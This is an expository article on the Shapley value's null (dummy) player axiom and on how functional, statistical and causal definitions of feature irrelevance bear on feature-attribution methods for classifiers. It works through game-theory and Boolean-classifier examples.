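# When a feature is irrelevant to a classifier, and what the dummy axiom of Shapley values says about it

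## Classifiers, coalitional games and the axioms of 1953

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a number, meant to measure how much that feature mattered to the output. If a bank's model turns down a loan, for example, a method might give the applicant's income a large negative number and the postcode a zero. Many of these methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The best known is the software tool SHAP, according to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026).

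One axiom of the Shapley value, usually called the dummy axiom in machine-learning papers, requires that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. Whether this guarantees a score of zero for an irrelevant feature depends partly on what "irrelevant" means, and for a classifier it can mean several things. The model's output may never depend on the feature. It may depend on the feature for some applicants but not for the one being considered. The feature may also carry no information about the outcome being predicted, such as whether the borrower repays. The axiom comes from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, so what it requires of a classifier depends on how someone turns the classifier into a game.

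### Classifiers and Hamming distance

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a finite number of classes. The input consists of features, numbered 1 to m, each with a domain of possible values. The feature space contains every combination of those values, including combinations that never occur in real data, such as a four-year-old applicant with a mortgage. The classifier f assigns a class to each combination. Létoffé and colleagues also require that f is not constant. A function that always returns the same class leaves nothing to explain. The instance is the input v whose prediction someone wants to understand.

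Often, people can query a classifier but not inspect it. They submit an input and get back a class, but never see the formula or the weights. Such a classifier is called a black box. Submitting every possible input would reveal the function completely, but with just thirty yes/no features there are already more than a billion inputs.

The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ, regardless of the size of each difference. Raising an applicant's age from 30 to 31 gives a distance of one, and so does raising it from 30 to 80. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer, call this measure l0. It suits questions about relevance fairly well, because they usually concern which features have to change more than how far they change.

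A classifier with four binary features is small enough to write out in full, and it can serve as a test case for every sense of irrelevance. It returns class 1 if

(x4 and (not x1 or x3)) or (x1 and x2 and not x3 and not x4)

and class 0 otherwise. The instance is (0,0,1,1). At this input x4 is 1 and x1 is 0, so the first half of the formula is true and the class is 1. The table lists all sixteen inputs in the order (x1,x2,x3,x4), with the class of each and its Hamming distance from the instance.

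| Input | Class | Distance | Input | Class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 2 | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 3 |
| (0,0,0,1) | 1 | 1 | (1,0,0,1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 1 | 0 | (1,0,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,0,0) | 0 | 3 | (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 4 |
| (0,1,0,1) | 1 | 2 | (1,1,0,1) | 0 | 3 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 2 | (1,1,1,0) | 0 | 3 |
| (0,1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | (1,1,1,1) | 1 | 2 |

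### Coalitional games and the Shapley value

A coalitional game consists of a finite set N of players and a value function w, which assigns a number w(S) to every subset S of N. (Most authors write v for this function, and many call it the characteristic function.) A subset of players is a coalition, and N is the grand coalition. By convention, the empty coalition is worth zero. The game does not include moves or strategies.

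*Wartość Shapleya* (Malawski, 2008), a Polish survey of the subject, starts with three strawberry growers. A and B have each picked 300 baskets, and C has picked 250. A has a spot on a busy road where any number of baskets will sell at 3 złoty each. B and C have only a side road, where the price is 2 złoty. But C owns a van and can drive up to a thousand baskets into town, where they sell at 4 złoty each, and the trip and market fee together cost 200 złoty. The value function assigns to each of the seven possible groups, including single growers, the most it can earn. A alone can earn 900 złoty, B alone 600, and C alone 800 by driving to town. A and B together can earn 1,800 by selling everything at A's spot. C can earn 2,000 with either A or B by taking their baskets to town, and all three together can earn 3,200.

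The Shapley value splits the growers' 3,200 according to what each grower adds. The marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S that does not include i is w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S). This amount depends on who is already in the coalition. C adds 800 to the empty coalition, 1,100 to A, and 1,400 to A and B together. The Shapley value therefore averages each player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

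| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 900 | 900 | 1,400 |
| A, C, B | 900 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| B, A, C | 1,200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| B, C, A | 1,200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| C, A, B | 1,200 | 1,200 | 800 |
| C, B, A | 1,200 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Average | 1,100 | 950 | 1,150 |

C brings the fewest strawberries and gets the most money, because of the van.

Many orders put the same set of players in front of i, so it is quicker to sum over coalitions. With n players in all, the Shapley value of player i is

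φᵢ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can arrive in |S|! ways, the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders altogether. For C the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {A}, 1/6 for {B} and 1/3 for {A, B}, so the value is 800/3 + 1,100/6 + 1,400/6 + 1,400/3 = 1,150, as in the table.

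Instead of going through all these coalitions, one could remove a player from the full group and see what is lost. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, call this simpler measure the counterfactual value. It can be very different from the Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, worked out a glove market in which some players own a left glove, others own a right glove, and only a pair sells, for one dollar. With two owners of right gloves and one owner of a left glove, the group loses nothing if either right-glove owner is removed, since the other can still complete the pair. The counterfactual value of each is therefore zero. Their Shapley values are 1/6 each, because in one order out of six a given right-glove owner arrives just after the left-glove owner and just before the rival. The Shapley value thus gives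 credit to replaceable players, and features that duplicate one another are in much the same position as the two right gloves.

### The axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumed that players can evaluate every prospect that might arise from a play, and Shapley thought these prospects should include having to play a game. A game therefore needed a value for each player. He adopted von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions that utility is transferable between players, that games are cooperative, and that the characteristic function represents a game adequately. He then stated three axioms and derived the value as the only rule that satisfies them.

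Modern presentations usually have four. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names them as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. For a rule φ that assigns a payoff to every player in every game, they say:

- Efficiency: the payoffs of all the players add up to w(N).
- Symmetry: if i and j make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same payoff.
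- Additivity: if a third game's value function is the sum w + u, each player's payoff in it is the payoff from w plus the payoff from u.
- Null player axiom: if w(S ∪ {i}) = w(S) for every coalition S without i, then i receives zero.

A player who meets the condition in the last axiom is called a null player. Suppose the growers have a neighbour, D, who has no strawberries, no roadside land and no van. D doesn't change the earnings of any coalition by joining it, so D is a null player and gets nothing. The other three still receive 1,100, 950 and 1,150.

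When the players are a classifier's features, the empty coalition often has a nonzero value, because the model has an average output even before any feature is fixed. Efficiency then requires the Shapley values to sum to w(N) − w(∅). The definition of a null player stays the same, because it involves only differences between values of w.

Shapley's original list had no separate axiom for null players. The entry *Shapley vector* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the axioms in their older form: symmetry (renaming the players does not change what they get), linearity, and a condition on carriers. A carrier is a set T of players such that w(S) = w(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, so players outside T change no coalition's worth. The carrier axiom requires the payoffs of the players in T to add up to w(T).

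The carrier axiom combines efficiency and the null player axiom. The full set N is always a carrier, so the payoffs of all players add up to w(N), which is efficiency. Now let T be a carrier and let j be a player outside it. Then T ∪ {j} is also a carrier, and w(T ∪ {j}) = w(T). By the axiom, the payoffs in T add up to w(T), and so do the payoffs in T ∪ {j}, so j's payoff is zero. Conversely, efficiency and the null player axiom imply the carrier axiom. Everyone outside a carrier T is a null player and gets zero, so the players in T share all of w(N), which equals w(T).

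This probably explains why Shapley left null players off the list in 1967, when he described the value as the unique solution satisfying postulates of "symmetry, efficiency, and additivity". His statement is true if efficiency still means the carrier condition, but false under the modern, narrower meaning, because other rules also satisfy all three postulates, as the uniqueness proof shows.

### Null players and dummy players

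In game theory, a dummy player adds exactly their own stand-alone value to every coalition they join: w(S ∪ {i}) = w(S) + w({i}) for every S without i. For example, suppose the growers have another neighbour, E, who sells honey to one regular customer for 100 złoty and has no use for the van or the roadside spot. E adds 100 złoty to any coalition, so E is a dummy player and should get 100 złoty. A null player is a dummy player whose stand-alone value is zero. Malawski's Polish term for a dummy player is *gracz nieistotny*, literally an irrelevant or insignificant player, although such a player can still receive money and lacks only synergy with the others.

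The lecture notes *The Shapley value* accordingly state the dummy axiom of game theory as the requirement that a dummy player i receives w({i}). Combined with efficiency and additivity, this axiom is no stronger than the null player axiom. The game can be split into one part in which only i contributes, earning w({i}), and another that contains everything else. In the first part, all the other players are null players and receive zero, so by efficiency i receives w({i}). In the second, i is a null player and receives zero. By additivity, i receives w({i}) in the whole game, so either version can be used with the other axioms.

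But authors also use "dummy" for null players. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham write in their course slides, *The Shapley Value*, that "dummy players should receive nothing", which is the rule for null players. The journal article *Simplification of Shapley value for cooperative games via minimum carrier* likewise uses "dummy players" for those outside the smallest carrier, and proves that their payoff is zero. Machine-learning papers that use "dummy" for a player who gets zero are therefore following an existing usage in game theory. This does little harm in machine learning, because people there care about features that add nothing, and the two definitions agree for such features.

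A third use of the word causes more trouble. Many machine-learning papers state a dummy axiom for features that the model does not depend on. The null player axiom instead puts its condition on the value function, so a proof is needed that one condition implies the other.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

The uniqueness proof is short and relies heavily on the null player axiom. It uses simple games called unanimity games. For a non-empty set T of players, the unanimity game on T assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such games, and every game in which the empty coalition is worth zero can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way.

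We find the weights by starting with single players and working up to larger coalitions. Each coalition's weight is its value minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The economist John Harsanyi called these weights dividends in 1959. For the strawberry growers, they are 900 for A, 600 for B and 800 for C. The pair A and B has 1,800 − 900 − 600 = 300, the pair A and C also has 300, and the pair B and C has 600. The weight of all three together is 3,200 minus the six weights above, or −300. It is negative because the pairs' weights add up to 1,200, while the full group gains only 900 from cooperation.

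In a unanimity game on T multiplied by a weight α, a player outside T never changes the value of any coalition, so the null player axiom gives that player zero. The players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal payoffs. Efficiency makes the payoffs add up to α, so each member of T gets α divided by the number of players in T. These three axioms therefore fix the payoffs in each unanimity game, and additivity fixes the payoffs in the whole game as the sum over its unanimity games. C, for example, receives 800 alone, half of 300 from the pair with A, half of 600 from the pair with B, and a third of −300 from the full group, for a total of 800 + 150 + 300 − 100 = 1,150. The averaging formula satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

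The proof uses the null player axiom in only one step, to keep outsiders from taking a share of α, but it fails without that step. The simplest other rule that satisfies the three remaining axioms is equal division, which pays everyone w(N)/n. It is efficient, symmetric and additive, but it would give D, the neighbour with nothing to sell, 800 of the growers' 3,200 złoty. Any fixed mixture of equal division and the Shapley value also satisfies those three axioms. A player is called nullifying if every coalition that contains the player is worth zero. *Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that if the axiom gives zero to nullifying players instead of null players, and the other axioms stay the same, equal division is the only rule that satisfies them all.

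Two qualifications to the theorem matter for classifiers. The first concerns which games the axioms cover. Game theorists often consider only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging, but games built from classifiers need not be superadditive. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) gives a simple proof that covers all games, superadditive or not. It also identifies some narrower classes of games on which Shapley's axioms no longer single out one value, and restores uniqueness there by changing one of the axioms. Neyman showed that it is enough to impose the axioms on the games formed by adding and subtracting subgames of the single game being studied, rather than on every game.

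The second concerns additivity, the hardest of the four axioms to defend. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* point out that it assumes two games do not interact, while playing both at once might change how people behave in each. H. P. Young showed in 1985 that additivity can be replaced by the condition that a player's payoff depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this condition again yields the Shapley value alone. Null players still get zero under these axioms, so dropping additivity in this way does not avoid the null player property. In the game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that one, all zero, and so must get the same payoff.

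### What the null player axiom does not say

Under the dummy axiom, every null player has a Shapley value of zero, but a player with a Shapley value of zero need not be a null player. For example, suppose two buskers each earn 10 euros alone but nothing when they play side by side, because they drown each other out. The first to arrive adds 10 euros and the second takes 10 away, so each has a Shapley value of zero even though each changes the value of every coalition they could join. Contributions can cancel like this only if some are negative. If a player never lowers the value of a coalition, their Shapley value is zero only when all their contributions are zero, because every weight in the Shapley formula is positive. Whether a game built from a classifier has negative contributions depends on its value function.

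The axiom also makes no reference to classifiers. It requires an attribution method to ignore null players, and whether a classifier's irrelevant features are null players is a separate question. Naudot and colleagues write that axioms matter in explainable AI because they make explicit, among other things, "whether explanations ignore irrelevant features", but the null player axiom guarantees this only if the irrelevant features are null players. The four-feature classifier has sixteen inputs, and four features also form sixteen coalitions, but the table of classes is not a game. It gives the class of the input (1,0,1,0), but neither the table nor the definition of a classifier gives a value to the coalition of features 1 and 3. Someone has to decide what it means for a model to have only those two features, for instance by averaging the output over the values of the other two. Létoffé and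 colleagues note that the Shapley values are unique once the characteristic function is given, and that a different characteristic function leads to different values. Two people can therefore query the same black box, choose differently, and disagree about which features are null players without either having made a mistake.

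## Functional and statistical irrelevance, as defined by the 1990s

Irrelevance can be defined without game theory. By 1997, researchers had defined it in terms of the function a classifier computes, the probabilities in a dataset, and cause and effect. These definitions conflict even for classifiers with only two features.

### Functional irrelevance

Feature i is functionally irrelevant to a classifier if changing it alone never changes the output. Equivalently, two inputs at Hamming distance one that differ in feature i always receive the same class. With m binary features, each input has exactly one partner that differs from it only in feature i. The 2^m inputs therefore form 2^(m−1) pairs, and the class has to be the same within every pair.

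In the four-feature classifier, feature 2 is functionally relevant because changing it alone changes the class in only one of the eight pairs, from 0 at (1,0,0,0) to 1 at (1,1,0,0). These two inputs are far from the instance (0,0,1,1), differing from it in three and all four features respectively. Whether feature 2 matters to the prediction at that instance is a question of local irrelevance, which *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) defines separately.

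Mathematicians studied functional irrelevance long before anyone used it to explain classifiers. In the 1960s, Arto Salomaa proved theorems about essential variables, the variables on which a function depends. Couceiro and Lehtonen (2007), in *Generalizations of Świerczkowski's lemma and the arity gap of finite functions*, call a variable essential if some pair of inputs differs only in that variable but has different outputs. They call such a pair a witness of essentiality. An inessential variable is exactly a functionally irrelevant feature. In their 1997 survey, *Selection of Relevant Features and Examples in Machine Learning*, Avrim Blum and Pat Langley applied the same condition to the target concept, the true rule that a learner is trying to find, whereas an explanation usually concerns the classifier that the learner produced.

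Deleting a functionally irrelevant feature doesn't change any classification, because fixing it at any value leaves a function of the other features that gives every input the same class as before. If several features are each functionally irrelevant, one can delete them all together. If two inputs differ only in those features, one can turn the first into the second by changing one feature at a time. No step changes the class, so the two inputs have the same class.

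That walk may pass through inputs that never occur in real data, and the argument fails without them. Couceiro and Lehtonen give the example of a function defined only on inputs whose coordinates are all equal, which outputs their common value. No two inputs in its domain differ in just one coordinate, so every variable is inessential, yet the function isn't constant. Functional irrelevance therefore has to be defined over the whole feature space, including inputs that never occur, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage.

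A feature can appear in a classifier's formula and still be functionally irrelevant. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady income, 5 for a clean credit record and 1 for a landline, and approves anyone with at least 10. Applicants without a landline have 0, 5 or 10 points, so adding the landline's point never changes a decision, even though its weight is positive.

### Strong and weak relevance

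A statistician might ask instead whether a feature carries information about an outcome Y. The answer depends on how likely the inputs and outcomes are, and on what else one already knows. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tried four definitions of relevance on one example with five binary features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3, which leaves eight possible inputs, all equally likely. The outcome is 1 if exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1.

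| A feature is relevant if... | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| it appears in every Boolean formula for the outcome | X1 | X2, X3, X4, X5 |
| its value, taken alone, changes the probability of some outcome | none | all |
| its value changes the probability of some combination of the outcome and the other features | all | none |
| its value changes the probability of some outcome when all other features are known | X1 | X2, X3, X4, X5 |

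None of these sorts the features well. X1 is indispensable and X3 and X5 are useless, but a predictor needs either X2 or X4 and can do without the other. John and colleagues therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. Write Sᵢ for all the features except Xᵢ. The feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some values xᵢ and sᵢ that occur together with positive probability, and some outcome y,

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

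This is the definition in the last row of the table. Dropping a strongly relevant feature loses information even if all the others remain. A feature is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but the inequality holds when Sᵢ is replaced by some subset of the other features, possibly the empty one. Features that are neither strongly nor weakly relevant are irrelevant. In the example, X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

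A feature can easily stop being strongly relevant when another column is added to the data. John and colleagues imagine a medical dataset that includes each patient's social security number. No two patients share a number, so within the dataset the number alone determines the diagnosis, and an algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient set of features will pick it. No other feature in that dataset is strongly relevant, because a feature such as blood pressure adds no information about the diagnosis once the number is known.

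To compare these notions with functional irrelevance, let Y be the classifier's own output. Then every strongly relevant feature is functionally relevant. If learning Xᵢ changes the probability of some class with the other features fixed at sᵢ, then at least two values of Xᵢ give different classes when combined with sᵢ, and the two resulting inputs are a witness pair. The converse holds if every input has positive probability, because then every witness pair can occur in the data.

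Weak relevance is different because it doesn't require the classifier to use the feature. Suppose a bank's classifier uses only income, and postcodes correlate with income. The postcode is functionally irrelevant, but it is weakly relevant to the bank's decisions because it helps someone who doesn't know an applicant's income predict them. This can't happen if the features are statistically independent, because an unused feature then carries no information about the ones the classifier uses.

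If Y is the real outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, a classifier may depend on features unrelated to Y. John and colleagues built a dataset in which the outcome is 1 if A0 and A1 are both 1, or if B0 and B1 are both 1. They added a random feature and another that matches the outcome 75% of the time. ID3, an algorithm that learns decision trees, put the correlated feature at the root and used the random feature further down. The random feature is irrelevant to the outcome but not to the tree, so a score of zero would be right only if the score is meant to measure relevance to the outcome.

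### Exclusive-or and duplicated features

Exclusive-or returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, knowing one feature leaves the probability of class 1 at one half, so neither feature alone is associated with the class. But flipping either feature always changes the class, so both are functionally relevant. Both are also strongly relevant, because strong relevance takes the other feature into account.

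A method that examines features one at a time will therefore miss them. John and colleagues tested a harder version in which the outcome depends on whether the number of ones among five binary features is odd or even, with five random features mixed in. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes them one by one, so it begins with the five informative features together. It cut the error from 50% to zero.

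Duplicated features cause the opposite problem. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, as when a dataset records the same measurement under two names, and the outcome is their common value. Three classifiers fit the data perfectly: one returns x1, another returns x2, and a third returns 1 only if both are 1. All three give the same class on every input that can occur, but only feature 1 is functionally relevant to the first, only feature 2 to the second, and both to the third. Statistical relevance depends only on the inputs that occur, so in all three cases each feature is weakly but not strongly relevant.

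So data alone can't show which duplicate a classifier uses, no matter how much there is. Someone who can query the classifier can find out by submitting (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), although (0,1) and (1,0) never occur. Blum and Langley noted that if every feature appears twice, a learner may never see two examples that differ in only one feature.

The same thing happens with categorical features. A colour with four possible values is often given to a neural network as four yes/no indicators, exactly one of which is 1. Any three determine the fourth, so, as John and colleagues point out, all four count as irrelevant under most definitions. Changing a single indicator also produces an impossible input, with two colours or none.

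When two features are duplicates, both are functionally relevant but statistically irrelevant to a classifier that computes their exclusive-or. On data where X1 always equals X2, the output is always 0, so neither feature gives any information about it, even though flipping either one alone changes the class. *On abstract and concrete minions* (2025) uses exclusive-or as an example of a function whose inputs are all essential, but which becomes 0 everywhere and has no essential inputs when the two inputs are made identical.

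More features can lose their relevance in this way when each feature has more possible values. Couceiro and Lehtonen describe Salomaa's construction for k features with k possible values each. The function returns b at one particular input, whose values are all different, and c everywhere else. All k features are essential, but the function becomes constant when any two are made equal. This shows that statistical irrelevance doesn't imply functional irrelevance, and the postcode example shows that the converse fails too.

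### Causal irrelevance

David Galles and Judea Pearl gave a causal definition in *Axioms of Causal Relevance* (1997), published in the same volume as Blum and Langley's survey (dblp, *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 97*). Bonet (2001), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, informally asks whether changing X would alter Y when Z is fixed. Formally, X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z if setting X to different values never changes Y while Z is held at any values, whichever other variables W are also held fixed. "Setting" means intervening from outside, as an experimenter does, which breaks any correlation between X and its causes.

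If Z contains every other feature, this definition is the same as functional irrelevance. Bonet proves that X is a non-trivial argument of the equation for Y exactly when X is causally relevant to Y with all other variables fixed. If Z is empty, the definition requires more, because changing one feature may change others.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A neural network predicts a patient's recovery time from their initial health, their treatment and their care afterwards. Initial health affects which treatment a patient gets. Suppose the network depends only on treatment. Initial health is then functionally irrelevant to the network, but changing it would change the treatment and so the prediction. Saha and colleagues prove that their attribution measure gives zero to causally irrelevant features,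 and they relate this to the requirement that a feature the network doesn't depend on should score zero. But their condition for causal irrelevance covers interventions that leave other features free to respond, so initial health wouldn't meet it.

Bonet's axioms for causal relevance also help explain why exclusive-or and duplicate features are awkward to handle statistically. According to the strong union axiom, if X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z, it stays irrelevant when further variables are fixed, because the definition already allows for fixing any other variables. Statistical irrelevance lacks this property. In exclusive-or, X1 alone gives no information about the class, but it determines the class once X2 is known.

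Under the left intersection axiom, two variables are jointly causally irrelevant to Y if each is causally irrelevant to Y when the other is fixed. The proof changes first one variable and then the other, as in the walk through the feature space. The statistical version is false for duplicated features. Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information, and vice versa, but together they determine the outcome. The two versions differ because an experimenter could set the copies to different values, which an observer can't do.

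*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) relies on the fact that once every feature has a value, the model's output has the same distribution whether someone set those values or only observed them. A witness pair found in data is therefore as good as one found by experiment, but the data may not contain one.

### Influence

Functional relevance is all or nothing, so a feature that changes the class in one pair out of a billion counts the same as one that changes it in every pair. A feature's influence measures how often it matters. It is the probability that the class changes when we pick an input uniformly at random and change the feature to a different value, also picked at random. Influence is zero exactly when the feature is functionally irrelevant.

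In the four-feature classifier, feature 1 changes the class in 3 of its 8 pairs, feature 2 in 1, feature 3 in 3 and feature 4 in 7, so their influences are 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 7/8. Their sum, 1.75, is the average number of neighbours at Hamming distance one whose class differs from the input's.

A feature's influence can differ greatly from its association with the output. Both features of exclusive-or have an influence of 1, the highest possible, though neither is individually associated with the output. The weakly relevant postcode is associated with the bank's decisions but has an influence of zero. Influence also depends on treating all inputs as equally likely. Drawing inputs from real data and changing one feature in each could give a quite different probability, because inputs that make up much of the feature space may be rare among applicants.

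### What querying can show

Two queries are enough to show that a feature of a black-box classifier is functionally relevant, if they form a witness pair. Anyone can check the result by repeating the queries. If a feature has influence p, finding a witness pair by trying random pairs takes 1/p attempts on average, so feature 2 of the four-feature classifier would take about eight.

Proving that a feature is irrelevant is much harder. Suppose an auditor has queried every input except one, and the feature has never made a difference. The feature is irrelevant if the missing input has the same class as its partner, the input that differs from it only in that feature, and relevant if the two classes differ. The auditor's results fit both possibilities. This is true whichever input remains, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't help. Without further knowledge of the classifier, the auditor has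 to query both inputs in all 2^(m−1) pairs.

For 30 binary features, that means 536,870,912 pairs, or just over a billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, this would take about twelve days for 30 features and more than 36 million years for 60.

Most auditors will have to sample instead. If the influence is p, the chance of seeing no change in n independent random pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so seeing no change in that many pairs puts the influence below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. That may well be good enough for a feature that is supposed to be unimportant. But with 30 features, 0.1% of the pairs is more than half a million, and the test can't show whether the feature matters in any of them.

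A single exception is especially hard to find by random sampling. Suppose a lender's classifier uses the postcode only when the other 29 features match one exact pattern. The chance that 3,000 random pairs include the one in which the postcode matters is about 1 in 179,000. Finding it with 95% probability would take around 1.6 billion random pairs, because sampling draws some pairs more than once. That is about three times the number of pairs that exist, so checking each pair once would take less computation.

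If the test samples real applicants, it bounds how often the feature matters for people like those in the sample, which may be what a regulator cares about. It provides no information about rare kinds of applicant, so it can't prove functional irrelevance either.

### When the model is known

Having the formula makes the task much easier in some cases, but not all. For example, a formula in disjunctive normal form joins conditions with "or", and each condition joins simple statements about features with "and". Crama et al. (1997) state that deciding whether such a formula is false for at least one input is NP-complete. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem is fast in every case.

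Testing for functional irrelevance is at least as hard. For any such formula Φ, we can add two new features z and u and define the classifier "(Φ or z) and u". If Φ is false at some input, then flipping z there changes the class when u = 1. If Φ is true everywhere, the class depends only on u, so z is irrelevant. The feature u keeps the classifier from being constant in this case. A fast test for whether z is irrelevant would therefore also be a fast test for whether Φ is ever false. A witness pair is always a short proof that a feature is relevant, but nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof of irrelevance for every irrelevant feature.

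Checking whether a feature matters can be hard even in a simple points system. The landline, worth 1 point with a threshold of 10, would matter only if an applicant's other points could add up to exactly 9. With many features and large whole-number weights, deciding whether some of the weights add up to a given number is the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete.

Relevance is easier to test in a decision tree, where each leaf corresponds to a list of conditions on the features along its path. To test feature i, one goes through the pairs of leaves with different classes and checks whether a single set of values for the other features could satisfy both lists. If so, changing feature i alone can move an input from one leaf to the other, so the feature is relevant. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of leaves, not exponentially with the number of features. *Axiomatic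 Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise lists decision trees and monotonic functions among the classifiers for which certain explanation queries take polynomial time.

Many other models lack this advantage. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that several explanation queries are NP-hard for decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and some kinds of neural network. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a check can still succeed on a particular model. We can give two copies of a classifier to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, and require the copies to have the same value for every feature except i but return different classes. If the solver finds such values, they are a witness pair, and if it proves that none exist, feature i is functionally irrelevant. *Logic-Based Explainability*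 reports that related encodings let solvers explain decision lists and random forests efficiently, while medium-sized and large neural networks remained a challenge in 2024.

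## The dummy axiom is carried over to classifiers, 2010 to 2019

Starting in 2010, researchers connected functional irrelevance, which is a property of a feature in a classifier, to the null player axiom, which is about players in a game. Some built a game from the classifier and applied Shapley's axioms to that game, while others rewrote the axiom to mention features directly. Their versions of the axiom have similar names but different conditions.

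### Features as players

Before 2010, general-purpose explanation methods hid one feature at a time and measured how the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed that this fails for the expression (1 OR 1). Hiding either 1 leaves the result at 1, so both features score zero, although nothing else could explain the result. The two owners of right gloves have counterfactual values of zero for the same reason. Štrumbelj and Kononenko adopted the Shapley value to avoid these false zeros, and with it the dummy axiom, which the Shapley value satisfies.

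In their game, the players are the features. The value of a coalition S is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S, minus its average output over all inputs. Every input counts equally, and the output can be a class (1 or 0) or the probability of a class. For the classifier x1 OR x2 at the instance (1, 1), the average over all four inputs is 3/4, and fixing either feature at 1 raises the average to 1. The coalitions {1}, {2} and {1,2} each have value 1/4, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/8.

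Štrumbelj and Kononenko state the dummy axiom for players, as the null player axiom, and then interpret it to mean that a feature with no influence on the prediction scores zero. This step needs a proof, which is short if "no influence" means functional irrelevance. The inputs that agree with the instance on S can be sorted into groups whose members differ only in feature i. If i is functionally irrelevant, all members of a group have the same output. Adding i to S keeps one member of each group, so the average output stays the same. Feature i is therefore a null player and scores zero.

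For binary features, the converse is also true, so a null player in this game is functionally irrelevant. A null player i adds nothing to the coalition of all the other features, so flipping i at the instance doesn't change the output. If another feature, j, is left out of that coalition, the effect of flipping i must average to zero over the two values of j. The effect is zero at the instance's value of j, so it is zero at the other value too. Leaving out more features extends the argument to inputs at greater Hamming distances, until it covers the whole feature space.

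This converse can fail when a feature has three values. Let feature 1 be binary and let feature 2 take the values 0, 1 and 2. A classifier returns 1 at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2), and 0 at (1,1) and (0,2). At the instance (0,0), feature 1 alone is worth 0, and feature 2 is worth 1/3 with or without feature 1. Feature 1 is therefore a null player, yet flipping it changes the class whenever feature 2 is 1 or 2.

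The proof that irrelevant features are null players also depends on keeping the same classifier throughout. In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a game in which each coalition has a classifier retrained on only its features. A bank's classifier may ignore postcodes, but a classifier retrained without income would probably use them. Adding the postcode to the empty coalition would then change its value, so the postcode would not be a null player.

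*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) defines a coalition's worth as the conditional expected output given the instance's values for the coalition's features, minus the expected output when no feature values are given. Under this definition, an unused postcode that correlates with income can again add value. But the paper's algorithm treats the features as statistically independent, which makes functionally irrelevant features null players again.

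To estimate the score of feature i, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random order of the features and a random input, then builds two new inputs. Both take the instance's values for the features before i in the order and the random input's values for the features after it. One takes feature i from the instance, and the other takes it from the random input. The estimate is the average difference between the classifier's outputs for the two inputs.

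The two inputs can differ only in feature i, so if i is functionally irrelevant, every difference is exactly zero. The estimate is then zero too, however few samples the algorithm takes. A non-zero estimate proves that i is functionally relevant, because at least one sampled pair must be a witness pair.

### The influence measure of 2015

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, asked how much each feature influences a classifier's decisions overall, rather than one prediction. They assume only a dataset B of inputs that an unknown classifier f has already labelled. Their setting has no coalitions. They generalise the game from players that are either present or absent to features that can have several values.

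One version of the dummy axiom for classifiers is defined on a dataset B of labeled inputs. Feature i is a dummy if any two inputs in B that differ only in feature i have the same label, and the axiom requires every dummy to score zero. If B contains the whole feature space, a feature is a dummy exactly when it is functionally irrelevant. In a smaller dataset, a feature can be a dummy just because no two inputs differ only in that feature.

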